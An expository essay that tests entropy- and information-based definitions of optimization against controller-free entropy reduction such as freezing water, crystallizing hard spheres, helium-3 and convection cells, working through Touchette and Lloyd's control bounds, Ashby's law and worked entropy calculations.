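# Entropy reduction without a controller as a test of information measures of optimization

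## The counterexample and the claims it is meant to break

Optimization, in the broad sense used in control theory and the study of goal-directed systems, means bringing a system into a small set of outcomes out of the many it might have reached. Some accounts measure it in bits, as the entropy that a process removes from a system or the information that a controller uses to remove it. Entropy is roughly the breadth of the range of states a system might be in. Ordinary physics poses a problem for these accounts because many processes narrow that range without a controller. For example, water freezes, heated fluids settle into regular cells, and thin clouds of gas collapse into stars.

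A tray of water left outdoors on a frosty night freezes. In the liquid, the molecules slide past one another and can take an enormous number of arrangements. In the ice, each molecule can do little more than vibrate about its place in a crystal, so the number of possible arrangements is a tiny fraction of what it was. Quanta Magazine (2022) illustrates entropy with a similar comparison: a cloud has higher entropy than an ice cube because water molecules can form a cloud in many more ways than they can form a crystal.

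Nobody measured where the molecules were, and no device pushed stray ones back into line. The cold air took up heat and the crystal grew. (A kitchen freezer would muddy the example. It has a thermostat, which does measure something, namely the temperature of the air inside, and which switches the compressor on and off accordingly.)

If narrowing the range of outcomes is optimization, then the frost optimized the water. Many people will find that absurd and conclude that something is wrong with measuring optimization by entropy. At least four different claims link entropy, information and optimization, and freezing has very different implications for them. Writers often confuse these claims, and distinguishing them requires a few definitions.

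### Entropy, information and control

Shannon entropy is the average number of bits needed to say which state a system is in, given a probability distribution over its states. For a system X that is in state x with probability p(x), the formula is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all the states. Suppose a coin lies under one of eight cups, each equally likely. Three yes-or-no questions are enough to find it, and the formula gives 3 bits. Now suppose someone tilts the table so that the coin always slides to one of the first two cups, with equal chances. One question is enough, the entropy is 1 bit, and the tilt has removed 2 bits.

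Entropy in this sense is a property of the distribution, not of the coin, which was under one particular cup all along. So saying that a process reduces entropy always means that a range of starting cases (many coins, many trays of water) leads to a narrower range of endings.

Thermodynamic entropy is physical entropy, measured through heat and temperature. A body at absolute temperature T that slowly gives off heat Q loses entropy Q/T. Shannon entropy corresponds to thermodynamic entropy when the states in Shannon's formula are the microscopic states of matter, though the formula also applies to other states, such as those of coins under cups. When the two correspond, dividing the thermodynamic entropy by Boltzmann's constant times ln 2, about 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin, converts it to bits. The physicists Touchette and Lloyd use this conversion in *Information-theoretic approach to the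 study of control systems* (2004) to translate bits removed from a system into heat. They add that the link with physics holds only where the thermodynamic relation between heat and entropy applies, and that their own results about control do not depend on physics.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes it in just these terms, as a reduction of uncertainty. In symbols,

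I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C),

where H(X|C) is the entropy of X that remains, on average, once one knows C. Return to the eight cups before the tilt, and add a camera that reports only whether the coin is in the left four or the right four. With the report in hand, four cups remain possible and the uncertainty is 2 bits, so the mutual information between report and coin is 1 bit. A report that came from tossing another coin would leave all 3 bits in place, and the mutual information would be zero.

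Touchette and Lloyd use these quantities to model control. A system starts in state X and ends in state X′. A controller is a part of the world, separate from the system, whose state C selects the system's dynamics. Each value of C has a rule, which may involve randomness, that takes the system's starting state to its final state. Sensing is a process that makes the controller's state depend on the system's state before the controller acts.

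A blind policy is statistically independent of the system's state, so I(X;C) = 0. Engineers call this open-loop control, and Touchette and Lloyd give the throttle and the hand brake as examples. Pulling the same lever every time is a blind policy, and so is choosing a lever at random. A sighted policy depends on the system's state, so I(X;C) > 0. Engineers call this closed-loop or feedback control. A sighted policy need not be good, since a controller can have full information and still pull the worst lever.

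Touchette and Lloyd give an example in which a controller needs information about a system to reduce its entropy. The system is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller can either leave the bit alone or flip it. A blind controller can't reduce the entropy, because the bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 after a flip. A controller that has read the bit can flip it whenever it is 1. The bit then always ends at 0, so the controller has used one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy.

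Freezing appears to lower a system's entropy without a controller, which is a separate part that senses the system and selects its dynamics.

### Why the second law lets the water lose entropy

Water can freeze without violating the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out a fall in total entropy only for an isolated system. The tray is not isolated, because it gives off heat to the air. Suppose the water is at its freezing point, 273 kelvin, and the air is at −10 °C, or 263 kelvin. When an amount of heat Q passes from the water to the air, the water loses entropy Q/273 and the air gains Q/263, which is about 4 per cent more, so total entropy rises. If the air were at +5 °C, the same transfer would lower total entropy, which is why the tray does not freeze on a mild night.

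A more microscopic argument leads to the same conclusion. At the finest level of description, the laws of mechanics never take two different states of an isolated whole into the same state. If two states of the water end up alike, the difference between them must have passed to something outside the water. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), apply this reasoning to blind control and conclude that the controller and the environment together must gain at least as much entropy as the system loses.

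A toy version has two bits, one for the system and one for its surroundings. The system's bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the surroundings' bit starts at 0. The dynamics then swap the two values. The system's bit is now always 0, so its entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0, while the entropy of the surroundings has risen from 0 to 1 bit. No two joint states have merged. The surroundings' bit now records the system's original value, but the swap created that record. Before the swap, the surroundings' bit carried no information about the system and selected nothing.

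### Four claims, and Ashby's law

The claims that people have in mind when they connect entropy with optimization are these:

1. Optimization is entropy reduction.
2. Entropy reduction implies that something had information about the system.
3. Entropy reduction beyond what any blind policy can achieve implies that the controller had information about the system.
4. The amount of optimization equals the amount of information used.

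W. Ross Ashby, a British cyberneticist, formulated the law of requisite variety in the 1950s, using "variety" to mean the number of distinct possibilities. He considered a regulator that protects something, such as an animal's body temperature, against outside disturbances. Suppose that, for any one response of the regulator, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. With eight possible disturbances and one response, there are eight outcomes. With two responses, the regulator can at best give pairs of disturbances the same outcome, which leaves four outcomes, and with four responses it can reduce them to two. The number of outcomes can never be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online reference work Principia Cybernetica, states the general principle that a controller can control something only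 to the extent that it has enough internal variety to represent it.

This version needs no probabilities. Ashby himself, in *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), remarked that its concepts are more primitive than entropy, and connected the law with a theorem of Claude Shannon's on how much noise a correction channel can remove. The version in terms of entropy came from a later extension, which *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* credits to Aulin:

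H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K.

D is the disturbance, R is the regulator's response, and E is the outcome in the variables that matter. K stands for buffering, the passive protection that absorbs disturbances without a response from the regulator. H(R|D) measures ignorance. It is zero when the disturbance fully determines the response and equals H(R) when the response is independent of the disturbance.

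In an example with no buffering, eight equally likely disturbances make H(D) = 3 bits, and a regulator that uses four responses equally often has H(R) = 2 bits. If the disturbance determines the response, the entropy of the outcome can be as low as 3 + 0 − 2 = 1 bit. If the regulator picks among the same four responses at random, the bound is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 bits, the same as with no regulator, so having many responses helps only if they match the disturbances.

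The difference H(R) − H(R|D) is exactly the mutual information between response and disturbance. So one can rearrange the law as

H(D) − H(E) ≤ I(R;D) + K.

The left side is an entropy reduction. When K is zero, each bit of reduction requires at least one bit of information about the disturbance, so claim (2) is a theorem. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a notebook page on Ashby's work, describes the law as a very simple theorem of information theory, which seems fair given the entropy form. The general claim that entropy reduction always implies information comes from forgetting that K can be nonzero.

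The good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970, has encouraged the same thought. They concluded from it that a living brain, so far as it succeeds as a regulator, must form models of its environment. A regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an output. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* explains that the theorem actually establishes this much: if a regulator makes the entropy of the output as low as possible and does not randomize needlessly, its response is a deterministic function of the system's state.

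A function that gives the same response to every state is also deterministic, so that result is weaker than it sounds. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* acknowledges that in some setups the good regulator is a constant function, and a constant response has no mutual information with anything. So this theorem does not establish claim (2) either.

### A map that needs no information

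Claim (2) is false. *Proof Explained*, an exposition of Touchette and Lloyd's work for readers in agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems), gives a very small counterexample. The states are the 32 strings of five binary digits. The dynamics take every string to the same output string, whatever the controller does. If all 32 starting strings are equally likely, the entropy falls from 5 bits to zero. If the controller does the same thing every time, neither it nor anything else in the setup has any information about the starting string.

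*Proof Explained* concedes that an onlooker who saw only the states might naively credit a well-informed policy with the entropy reduction, when it is due to the dynamics. No policy could do better than a blind one here, since there is no entropy left to remove. Touchette and Lloyd had already noted the one-bit version in 2004, where a rule that takes both 0 and 1 to 0 forces the system to 0 without requiring any information. Their 2000 paper makes the same observation about dissipative dynamics in general, which map many states to fewer.

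The controller in this example is idle, but the example also works when the controller's action matters. In a variant from *Proof Explained*, one action sends every string to a single output and every other action leaves the string unchanged, so the entropy falls to zero only if the controller takes the right action. The controller can take that action without knowing anything about the string, just as someone can press the reset button on a counter without reading the display.

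Pressing the reset button does require knowing which button it is. That is information about the dynamics, which the mutual information between C and X does not measure. *Proof Explained* lists the lack of any theorem about modelling the dynamics among its open problems. A defender of claim (2) could therefore argue instead that someone must have known how the system works. This may well be right for a machine that someone designed, but it is a different claim, and the theorems in this area do not support it.

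An appeal to physics does not rescue the claims either, because it does not show that the environment had the information beforehand. The laws of mechanics never merge states of an isolated system, so a map that sends every state to one can only describe part of a larger system, and the rest of that system must carry the differences between the original states. In the example of the swapped bits, the surroundings' bit was 0 in every case before the swap, so it had no mutual information with the system. It acquired a record of the system's old state only through the swap. It is true that something ends up with information about the system's old state, but this restates the second law and holds for every process that removes entropy, so it cannot distinguish the processes that involve sensing.

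### What replaces it

The repair is to subtract whatever blind action could have achieved. Write ΔH for the entropy reduction H(X) − H(X′). The blind baseline is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution, under the given dynamics. Touchette and Lloyd proved in 2000, and again by a different route in 2004, that

ΔH ≤ blind baseline + I(X;C).

Claim (3) is that if a controller removes more entropy than the baseline, it had at least as much information as the excess. The 2004 proof treats a controller that observes the system as a collection of controllers without observations, one for each possible observation, each acting on the narrower range of states which that observation leaves open. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* restates the inequality for a single round of observation and action, the case this form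 of the theorem covers.

For the map that sends all 32 strings to one, the blind baseline is the full 5 bits, so the excess is zero and the theorem correctly requires no information. For the single bit with a "leave" lever and a "flip" lever, the baseline is zero, so removing one bit of entropy requires one bit of information. The inequality has the same form as the rearranged version of Ashby's law, with the blind baseline in place of K.

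Touchette and Lloyd's inequality sets an upper bound, in which each bit a controller gathers allows at most one further bit of entropy reduction. Claim (4), that optimization and information come in equal amounts, turns this inequality into an equation. Touchette and Lloyd do not make this claim, although their description of feedback control as "essentially a zero sum game" can suggest it. They define the efficiency of a controller as the entropy reduction it gains over open-loop control, divided by the information it gathers, and they call a controller "optimal" only if its efficiency is 1. Many controllers have an efficiency below 1.

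Touchette and Lloyd's example of a noisy sensor shows that the same information can yield different reductions in entropy. A quantity is normally distributed around zero, and a sensor reads it with normally distributed noise of equal variance. The controller tries to bring the quantity to zero by subtracting the reading. By their formulas, the sensor supplies half a bit of information, but the entropy reduction is zero because the subtraction replaces the original variation with an equal amount of noise. If the controller subtracts only half the reading, the information is unchanged, but the controller removes half a bit of entropy, the most the theorem allows. An equation between optimization and information would have to give both controllers the same score, so the theorem falls short of one.

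*Proof Explained* gives a case with a larger gap. A controller must guess a five-digit binary string, which becomes 00000 if the guess is right and otherwise stays the same. The controller sees the first four digits and always guesses 1 for the last. If all strings are equally likely at the start, this lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. The blind baseline is 1 bit, so the excess reduction is 1.17 bits, although the controller had 4 bits of information. Claim (4) is therefore false as a general statement about controllers. Someone could still adopt it as a definition, with "amount of optimization" meaning the information used, but the drawback is that wasted information would count as optimization.

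### Is entropy reduction what optimization means?

Claim (1) is a proposal about how to use a word, so no proof could settle it. As stated, it is also stronger than most of what people in the field have written. *Proof Explained* calls entropy reduction a hallmark of an optimizer. It looks at the change in entropy instead of the final value because reaching a narrow range of outcomes from a wide range of starting states is more impressive than starting narrow and staying there. Touchette and Lloyd treat the ability to limit entropy as necessary but not sufficient for control. They study entropy because it measures dispersion and uncertainty, and they allow that other applications may call for other quantities, such as the relative entropy between the system's distribution and a target (a measure in bits of how far one distribution lies from another).

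The discussion under *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* shows why the identification is awkward even for devices that plainly regulate. One critic objects that minimizing the entropy of an output narrows its distribution but leaves open where that distribution should lie. The reply grants that low entropy is often necessary for achieving a goal but not sufficient, and compares two thermostats. One leaves a room anywhere between −25 °C and 75 °C, with all temperatures equally likely, and so achieves an average of 25 °C. A better one keeps the room close to 25 °C.

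Entropy captures this improvement well. If the better thermostat keeps the room between 24 °C and 26 °C, again with all temperatures equally likely, the range is fifty times narrower and the entropy is about 5.6 bits lower. But a faulty thermostat that holds the room between 59 °C and 61 °C gives exactly the same entropy, even though the room is too hot to live in. Other measures of optimization avoid this problem by ranking outcomes by preference and measuring how far up the ranking the system ends.

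### Which claims freezing threatens

Freezing conflicts most directly with claim (1). The water's entropy falls, so by that definition the frost has optimized the water. Whether this refutes the claim depends on what one wants to use the word "optimization" for. Someone who is content to call a ball's descent to the bottom of a crater a weak kind of optimization can say the same of freezing without difficulty. But the example is a serious problem for anyone who wants the definition to distinguish thermostats, animals and engineers from the rest of nature, because freezing water also meets it.

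Freezing looks like a straightforward counterexample to claim (2), provided that nothing in the process senses the water. The example of the 32 strings had already refuted the claim on paper, but freezing would show that the failure doesn't depend on an invented rule. Processes that reduce many possible states to a few without sensing any of them are common in nature, so anyone who infers a well-informed controller from a fall in entropy will often be wrong.

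The equation in claim (4) also fails if "optimization" means the whole entropy reduction, because the reduction is large and the information used appears to be zero. If it means only the excess over the blind baseline, the frost is not a counterexample to the equation, and the noisy sensor remains the better objection.

Claim (3) looks safe from the counterexample. A blind policy can leave water alone in cold air, so the baseline already includes the entropy the water loses there, and the theorem does not require anyone to have information. But the baseline includes all the entropy reduction that blind action could have achieved under the same dynamics, so a controller that sensed the water and used what it sensed would get credit only if it removed more entropy than that.

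## Counting the entropy lost when a liquid freezes

The argument so far depends only on water losing entropy when it freezes. The amount lost is easy to calculate from the heat the water gives off, and calculating it properly shows which crystals really are counterexamples.

### Water and gold

Water at its freezing point gives off heat without getting any colder until all of it has turned to ice. This is its latent heat, which OpenEd Manitoba's *The Second Law of Thermodynamics* puts at 6.01 kilojoules per mole. A mole of water weighs 18 grams, a little more than a tablespoonful, and contains 6.02 × 10²³ molecules. The temperature stays at 273.15 kelvin throughout, so the water's loss of entropy is simply the heat divided by that temperature:

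6010 / 273.15 ≈ 22.0 joules per kelvin per mole.

LibreTexts' *Entropy Changes Associated with State Changes* gives 22.1 for the same quantity, a difference too small to matter here. One bit per molecule is 5.76 joules per kelvin per mole, by the conversion given earlier. Water therefore loses 22.0 / 5.76 ≈ 3.8 bits per molecule when it freezes, and 18 grams of it lose about 2.3 × 10²⁴ bits. This means the liquid has on average about 14 times as many possibilities per molecule as the ice.

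Gold freezes at 1337 kelvin and gives off about 12.4 kilojoules of heat per mole, twice as much as water. But its freezing temperature is nearly five times as high, so it loses less entropy, about 9.3 joules per kelvin per mole, or 1.6 bits per atom. Gold atoms are also much heavier than water molecules, so eighteen grams of gold contain far fewer particles and lose only about 9 × 10²² bits in total. Water thus loses a little over twice as much entropy as gold per particle but about 26 times as much per gram, so a comparison of the two is meaningful only once the unit is chosen.

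The same heat determines how much entropy the surroundings gain. In an example from the University of Texas at Austin's *Entropy Change of Surroundings (and Total)*, water freezes in surroundings at −5 °C, or 268.15 kelvin. The surroundings gain 6010 / 268.15 ≈ 22.4 joules per kelvin, so the total entropy rises by 0.4 joules per kelvin. In bits per molecule, the water loses 3.82 and the surroundings gain 3.89, a net gain of 0.07.

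The liquid's entropy loss is the heat it releases divided by its freezing temperature, and the surroundings' gain is the same heat divided by their own temperature. The surplus of gain over loss therefore grows as the surroundings get colder. An easy mistake is to use the surroundings' temperature for both, which makes the loss and gain cancel exactly, as if nothing drove the process. OpenEd Manitoba's *Section 72 Second Law Questions and Worked Answers* (2025) works through a similar calculation for water in a freezer, where the water loses 21.9 joules per kelvin and the surroundings gain 24.4, a surplus of 2.5. Those figures imply a freezer at about −28 °C.

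### What raw bits do to claim (1)

If optimization is entropy reduction, as claim (1) has it, then freezing 18 grams of water counts as 2.3 × 10²⁴ bits of optimization. Any deliberate act described at the scale of everyday objects removes far fewer bits. A shuffled pack of 52 cards can be in any of 52! orders, so putting it into one agreed order removes log₂(52!) ≈ 226 bits, about as many as 60 water molecules lose when they freeze. Shelving a million randomly ordered books alphabetically removes about 18 million bits, about as many as water loses in forming a speck of ice some 50 nanometres across.

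A defender of claim (1) can fairly object that the comparison mixes two levels of description, since it counts the orders of the cards but the positions and motions of individual water molecules. Using a single level for both would not help the defender much, whichever level is chosen.

If we count microscopic states everywhere, sorting a pack of cards barely affects the total entropy. Warming the pack by a thousandth of a degree adds more than 10¹⁹ bits, so someone who sorts the cards with warm hands raises the pack's entropy overall and, by this measure, does the opposite of optimizing.

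Suppose instead that we count only everyday states. The tray is then certainly liquid in the evening and certainly frozen in the morning, so its entropy is zero both times and the frost has removed none. This answer comes entirely from the choice of variables, though many people will prefer it. Shannon's formula can be applied to any set of states and doesn't specify which set to use. Claim (1) therefore needs a further rule for choosing the description, and the distinction between the librarian and the frost would depend mostly on that rule.

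### How ice forms without a plan

Freezing consists of molecules joining and leaving a surface. This mechanism is understood well enough to check that nothing guides the selection among arrangements, even though the size of the number might suggest guidance.

Water below 0 °C does not freeze at once. Jungblut and Dellago (2016) recount in *Pathways to self-organization* that Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit found in 1724 that boiled water in sealed containers stayed liquid outdoors on nights as cold as −9 °C. When he dropped in small ice crystals, the water froze suddenly. Water that is still liquid below its freezing point is called supercooled, and it lacks a crystal large enough to grow.

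The effect of size is easier to see using the free energy of the water, which combines the entropy of the water and that of its surroundings in a single quantity. At fixed temperature T and pressure, when the free energy falls by ΔF, the total entropy of the water and surroundings rises by ΔF/T. Processes that lower the free energy can therefore happen by themselves, while those that raise it happen only as chance fluctuations, and larger rises are rarer.

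Molecules in the supercooled liquid jostle about, and now and then a few of them fall into an ice-like arrangement. In classical nucleation theory, such a cluster, or nucleus, is a small ball of radius R whose formation changes the free energy by

ΔF(R) = −(4/3)πR³ρ|Δμ| + 4πR²γ.

Here ρ is the number of molecules per unit volume of ice, |Δμ| is the free energy that each molecule saves by belonging to ice rather than liquid, and γ is the cost of a unit area of boundary between the two. The saving grows with the volume of the ball and the cost with its surface. For a small ball the surface wins, so adding molecules raises the free energy and the cluster tends to dissolve. For a large one the volume wins, and the cluster tends to grow. The turning point is the critical radius,

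R* = 2γ / (ρ|Δμ|).

At exactly 0 °C the saving |Δμ| is zero and the critical radius is infinite, so pure water does not begin to freeze on its own.

Jungblut and Dellago report simulations in which the critical cluster had about 8000 molecules at 15 degrees below melting and about 600 at 35 degrees below. The free-energy barrier fell from about 500 to about 80 times k_BT, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. The rate at which critical clusters appear depends exponentially on this barrier, so it rose by some 180 orders of magnitude between the two temperatures. These figures rely on classical nucleation theory, and Jungblut and Dellago warn that the theory's predicted rates often differ from measured ones by orders of magnitude. The general picture of a barrier followed by growth is much better established. In a real tray, the first ice usually forms on a speck of dust or on the wall, because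 a foreign surface lowers the free energy needed to form the boundary.

After that the crystal grows at its surface. Molecules from the liquid keep striking it, and molecules already attached keep shaking loose. A molecule that lands where it continues the lattice forms strong bonds with its neighbours and tends to stay, while one that lands askew forms weaker bonds and soon comes off or shifts. Well-placed molecules therefore accumulate, and the next arrivals can fit against them. The lattice can extend for billions of molecules, although each molecule interacts only with those around it.

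Simulations of a nucleus near the critical size also show how little the outcome depends on anything like a design. Researchers run the simulation many times from the same arrangement of molecules, giving them new random velocities each time. From a critical nucleus, half the runs end in a crystal and half in a liquid, depending on the thermal motion of the molecules.

### Spheres that freeze because of entropy

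Unlike ice, hard spheres do not fit the common idea that a crystal must have low entropy because it is orderly. Hard spheres are idealized balls that cannot overlap and otherwise exert no force on one another. All their permitted arrangements have the same potential energy. Freezing therefore releases no latent heat of the ordinary kind to offset a loss of entropy, so if hard spheres crystallize, entropy itself must be the cause.

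Physicists found this hard to believe. At a symposium in Hoboken, New Jersey, in 1957, a group that included several Nobel laureates voted on whether hard spheres freeze, and Jungblut and Dellago report that the vote was a tie. That same year, Berni Alder and Thomas Wainwright published computer simulations that followed the spheres from collision to collision and showed that they freeze. Wood and Jacobson found the same result by sampling arrangements at random. *The elusive fluid-and-crystal coexistence state in simulations of monodisperse, hard-sphere colloids* (2024) reports that the result still remained controversial for at least two decades because it implied that a crystal could have more entropy than a fluid.

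At high density, the crystal has the higher entropy because each sphere has more room to move. Royall, Charbonneau and colleagues (2023), in *Colloidal Hard Spheres*, put the density at which randomly packed spheres jam at about 64 per cent of the volume. A crystal can reach 74 per cent. So at 64 per cent the jammed spheres have almost no space to move, whereas those in a crystal have gaps between neighbours of about 5 per cent of a sphere's diameter. Every position a sphere can reach within its gap counts as a further state. The crystal loses entropy because its spheres have fixed average positions, but at high density it gains more from this extra room. *Frenkel's entropy-exchange mechanism in monodisperse, nearly hard-sphere colloids* (2025) describes the same exchange as a loss of long-range configurational entropy for a gain in short-range vibrational entropy. According to *Soft Condensed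 Matter (Materia Condensata Soffice)*, the crystal has the higher entropy between roughly 54.5 and 74 per cent.

Later experiments used colloids, which are suspensions of particles small enough for thermal motion to keep them moving. In 1986 Peter Pusey and Bill van Megen prepared suspensions of plastic spheres at increasing concentrations and left them to stand. After four days the least concentrated was still fluid, the next ones contained both fluid and iridescent crystal, and denser ones had crystallized throughout. At the highest concentrations the spheres got stuck in a disordered glass. Royall and colleagues note that Pusey and van Megen used the points where the phases appeared to set the effective concentrations, so the agreement with the predicted freezing point is not an independent check. The order in which the phases appeared is better evidence. The comparison of entropies comes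 from simulations; the experiment did not measure entropy.

Freezing therefore raises the entropy of the spheres when the density is held fixed at a value where the crystal is stable, so this case can't serve as an example of a process that removes entropy. At fixed pressure, however, freezing lowers their entropy.

The reason is that the spheres take up less space when they freeze. At the pressure where fluid and crystal coexist, spheres fill 49.17 per cent of the fluid and 54.31 per cent of the crystal, according to the consensus figures of Royall and colleagues. In units of the cube of the diameter, each sphere therefore has a volume of 1.065 to itself in the fluid and 0.964 in the crystal. Neither phase has the advantage in free energy at coexistence, and the energy per sphere is the same in both, so the change in entropy must satisfy TΔS = PΔV. The pressure in matching units is 11.56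 k_BT, which gives

ΔS = 11.56 × (0.964 − 1.065) k_B ≈ −1.17 k_B per sphere.

*Ising Model for the Freezing Transition* (Troncoso and Cerdeiriña, 2023) quotes an entropy change of −1.16 k_B per sphere from simulations of hard spheres freezing. This is a loss of 1.7 bits per sphere, close to the 1.6 bits that gold loses per atom. The pressure does work on the spheres as they pack into a smaller volume. They cannot store this energy, so it passes to the surroundings as heat.

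The crystal has the same lattice in both cases, but at fixed density it is compared with a fluid squeezed into the same volume, and at fixed pressure with a fluid that had more space. The claim that "hard spheres lose entropy when they crystallize" is therefore incomplete unless we also state whether density or pressure is fixed.

### Helium-3 and the clusters of six

Helium-3, a rare form of helium, can gain entropy when it freezes, even at fixed pressure. Each nucleus has a spin, which can be pictured as a small arrow pointing up or down. In the solid, each atom stays near its own place and its spin points either way almost independently of the others, which gives one bit of entropy per atom. In the cold liquid, quantum mechanics makes the spins depend on one another, and the entropy falls towards zero as the temperature drops. Below about 0.3 kelvin, the solid therefore has more entropy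 than the liquid, by up to nearly one bit per atom.

The physicist Isaak Pomeranchuk worked this out in 1950 and realized that it could be used for refrigeration. Compressing a cold mixture of liquid and solid freezes more of the liquid, and the new solid absorbs heat from the rest, which cools the mixture. *The AB transition in Superfluid 3He* (2021) describes how Osheroff, Richardson and Lee found the first signs of superfluidity in helium-3 on its melting curve, work that later won them a Nobel Prize. According to *The first dozen years of the history of ITEP Theoretical Physics Laboratory* (2012), modern estimates put the lower limit of this cooling at about a thousandth of a kelvin, below which the spins in the solid lose their independence as well.

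An observer who looked only at the atoms' positions would see a regular crystal and a shapeless liquid, and would get the sign of the entropy change wrong, because the disorder is in the spins. The earlier problem of description therefore also arises within physics.

An experiment with plastic balls shows what happens when a more symmetric structure has no advantage in energy. In *Physicists watch entropy in action*, Johnston (2010) reports that Vinothan Manoharan and colleagues at Harvard filled thousands of tiny wells with water, a few balls one micrometre across, and many balls about a twelfth of that size. When large balls came very close together, the small ones could not fit between them and pushed on them only from the outside. This held the large balls together in clusters that the researchers could watch under a microscope.

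Six large balls formed either a highly symmetric octahedron or a less symmetric shape made of three joined tetrahedra. Both shapes have 12 contacts between balls and so the same energy, but the less symmetric one was about 20 times as common.

Most of that factor comes from counting arrangements. If the balls are numbered 1 to 6, there are 720 ways to assign them to the six positions in a shape, but some of these differ only by a rotation. An octahedron has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, so it has 720/24 = 30 distinct arrangements. The joined tetrahedra have 2 such rotations, and so 360 arrangements. The ratio is 12, as the team expected from rotations alone. They attributed the remaining factor of a little under two to vibration, since the joined tetrahedra are less rigid. A ratio of 20 to 1 at equal energy corresponds to an entropy difference of 4.3 bits.

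Later work supports the result. *Coupling between criticality and gelation in "sticky" spheres* (2018) found that octahedra make up about 5 per cent of isolated six-sphere clusters, which agrees with 1 in 21, and about 10 per cent when the clusters are part of a larger fluid. *Two-Dimensional Clusters of Colloidal Spheres* (2014) found that symmetry also had the most influence on how often flat six-sphere clusters took each of their equal-energy shapes. The result does not imply that large crystals avoid symmetry. Manoharan pointed out that real crystallization involves longer-range forces, which weaken the effect of entropy in the team's model, and that his clusters formed in isolation.

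The clusters do help explain the ice, however. The octahedron has fewer arrangements and no compensating advantage, so it is rare. Ice also has fewer arrangements than water, but its molecules give off heat when they bond, and below 0 °C the surroundings gain more entropy from that heat than the water loses. Hard spheres crystallize without bonding, because at high density the regular arrangement has more states than a disordered one. These outcomes could not have been predicted from how regular each structure looks.

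### Which crystals are counterexamples

Even water does not always lose entropy when some of it freezes. Suppose a perfectly insulated flask holds liquid water at −10 °C, and ice begins to form. The latent heat cannot escape, so it warms the contents, and freezing stops at 0 °C, when about an eighth of the water has turned to ice. Freezing this much removes about 2.78 joules per kelvin per mole, but the warming adds about 2.83, so the contents as a whole gain entropy.

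Because of the second law, an isolated system can never supply the counterexample. The entropy must be able to leave, usually as heat that passes into a heat bath, meaning surroundings so large that absorbing it hardly changes their temperature. To say that a crystal lost entropy as it formed, one has to specify what belongs to the system, whether its pressure or its volume stays fixed, the temperatures at the start and the end, and which microscopic variables are in the count. (A measure such as distance from thermal equilibrium would ask a different question again.)

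Given those specifications, the tray of water on a frosty night is a real instance. The water stays at atmospheric pressure, loses heat to the cold air, and ends with several fewer bits of entropy per molecule. Gold solidifying in a mould and hard spheres freezing at constant pressure are also instances, but hard spheres at constant volume and helium-3 between about 0.001 and 0.3 kelvin are not. The colloidal clusters example compares two possible end states, so it does not by itself show a fall in entropy from start to finish.

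This narrows the case against claim (2) but doesn't weaken it, because ordinary freezing still removes entropy with no apparent sensor, leaving aside crystals built to process information. The definition in claim (1) has the odder result that freezing water at constant pressure is optimization and freezing cold helium-3 is the reverse, although both end as regular crystals and nothing steers either of them.

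## Counting the entropy in convection, chemical patterns and gravitational collapse

The chemist Ilya Prigogine gave the name dissipative structures to ordered patterns that last only while energy or matter flows through a system. A convection cell, for example, disappears soon after the heating stops, whereas ice keeps its structure for as long as it stays cold, with nothing flowing through it. People often describe dissipative structures as islands of low entropy, but calculations support that description less often than one might expect. Because of this description, and because they look more organized than a crystal, they seem to strengthen the case against measuring optimization by entropy.

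### How a heated layer starts to turn

Suppose a thin layer of water lies between two horizontal plates, and the lower plate is slightly warmer. At first the water stays still and conducts heat upward. But gravity makes warmer fluid buoyant relative to colder fluid (Lautrup 2004, *Convection*). When a blob of warm water happens to drift up into cooler, heavier water, buoyancy pushes it further.

Viscosity drags on the rising blob, and heat leaks out of it until it is no longer lighter than its surroundings. Whether the blob keeps rising depends on the Rayleigh number,

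Ra = gαΔT d³ / (νκ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, α is the fraction by which the fluid expands per degree, ΔT is the temperature difference between the plates, d is the depth of the layer, ν is the viscosity divided by the density, and κ is the rate at which temperature differences spread. Between rigid plates, the still state becomes unstable at a Rayleigh number of about 1708. Water 5 millimetres deep at room temperature reaches this value when the plates differ by about one degree. A layer twice as deep needs only an eighth of that difference.

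Above the threshold, the water circulates in parallel rolls, each about as wide as the layer is deep, with neighbouring rolls turning in opposite directions. No part of the apparatus measures the flow or adjusts the heating in response.

### Prigogine's balance

Prigogine divided any change in a system's entropy into two parts. In the notation of Kay (1984),

dS = dSₑ + dSᵢ,

where dSᵢ is the entropy that irreversible processes produce inside the system and dSₑ is the entropy that it exchanges with its surroundings. The second law requires that dSᵢ is never negative, so the system's entropy falls only if it exports more than it produces. In a steady state it exports exactly as much as it produces, and dS is zero.

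At the onset of convection, about 120 watts pass through each square metre of the water layer. The heat enters at 294 kelvin and leaves at 293, so it carries out slightly more entropy than it brought in. The difference is 0.0014 joules per kelvin per second, or about 1.5 × 10²⁰ bits per second.

The balance determines only how the layer's entropy changes, so the layer can keep exporting a lot of entropy whether its own entropy is high or low. In the same way, a bath with the tap running and the plug out can hold a constant level of water at any depth.

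### Do the rolls have less entropy than still water?

*Order without design* gives the common view that convection is a more ordered state than conduction, with "higher negative entropy". Kita (2007), in *Principle of Maximum Entropy Applied to Rayleigh-Bénard Convection*, found the opposite for a dilute gas. He compared the two states at the same number of particles, volume, energy and energy flow, and found that the gas's entropy rose steadily, on average, as it went from conduction to convection rolls.

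Kita extended the calculation to rigid plates in *Entropy Change through Rayleigh-Bénard Convective Transition with Rigid Boundaries* (2007), with Rayleigh numbers from 1.2 to 10 times the critical value. In one run the gas stayed for a time in square and hexagonal patterns before it settled into rolls, which had the highest entropy of the periodic patterns he considered.

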